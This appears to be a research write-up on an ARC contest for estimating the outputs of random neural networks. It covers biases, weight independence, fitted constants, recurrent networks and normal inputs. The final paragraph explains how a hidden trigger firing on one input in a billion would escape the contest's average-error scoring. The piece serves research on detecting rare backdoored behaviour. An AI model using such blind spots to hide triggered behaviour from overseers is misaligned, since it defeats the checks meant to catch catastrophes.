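ARC's test for the AlgZoo networks avoids part of the problem. Researchers add enough random noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, then average an estimator's squared error over many noisy copies, so an estimator that always guessed the original accuracy would score badly. But entrants could still make their own noisy copies and fit a predictor to them, so a contest would need other precautions.

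### Which contest findings could carry over

The lack of biases probably matters least. Adding a constant to a neuron's input changes its mean and leaves every other cumulant the same, so cumulant propagation can easily include biases, and Wu and colleagues show how. The best Phase 1 entries relied more on the lack of biases, which let them average over input directions alone. They might still lose little accuracy with biases, because random inputs have nearly equal lengths at width 256. In trim_qewas's tests, biases made the analytic estimate more accurate.

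Independent random weights matter much more. Wide layers are nearly normal only because each neuron adds up many small contributions. In a random network of width 256, this reduces the second layer's skewness to about 0.025. Suppose training makes a neuron depend on only four neurons in the previous layer, with equal positive weights. If those four are independent and each has the usual skewness of 1.64, their sum has skewness 1.64/√4 = 0.82, more than 30 times the random network's value. An algorithm that drops higher cumulants because they are small in random networks could then make large errors.

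Entrants also fitted many constants to random networks, including the correction factor of 0.992 and the numbers 504aldo used to rebuild fourth cumulants. There is no reason to expect these values to suit trained networks. The proofs that the Kerdock set is nearly optimal average over random weights. The set would still give exact averages for polynomials of degree 5 or less, but nobody knows how much of a trained network's output such polynomials would capture.

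Reusing weights can create structure even without training. Each weight in a contest network acts at only one layer, while a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. Neyman and colleagues therefore expect random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, and think that solving the recurrent case could be major progress towards the general problem.

Normal inputs made both families of methods simpler. Cumulant propagation could start from exact cumulants, and the Kerdock set works because a standard normal distribution looks the same in every direction. One way to keep normal inputs is to put a generative model that turns normally distributed noise into realistic images or text in front of the network. Matolcsi objected in the discussion of the post that the estimator must then also handle the generative model, which developers must train on real data.

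The contest also measures accuracy differently from how ARC would need to for rare catastrophes. A hidden trigger that added 1 to an output of a Phase 2 network for one input in a billion would change the average by 10⁻⁹. The typical error of the entry that led in September was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100,000 times as large, so an entry could win while missing every such trigger. Even the answer key has a typical error of around 10⁻⁵, too large to detect the change. A contest on rare events would need to measure errors relative to the true probability and use networks built so that the organisers already know that probability.
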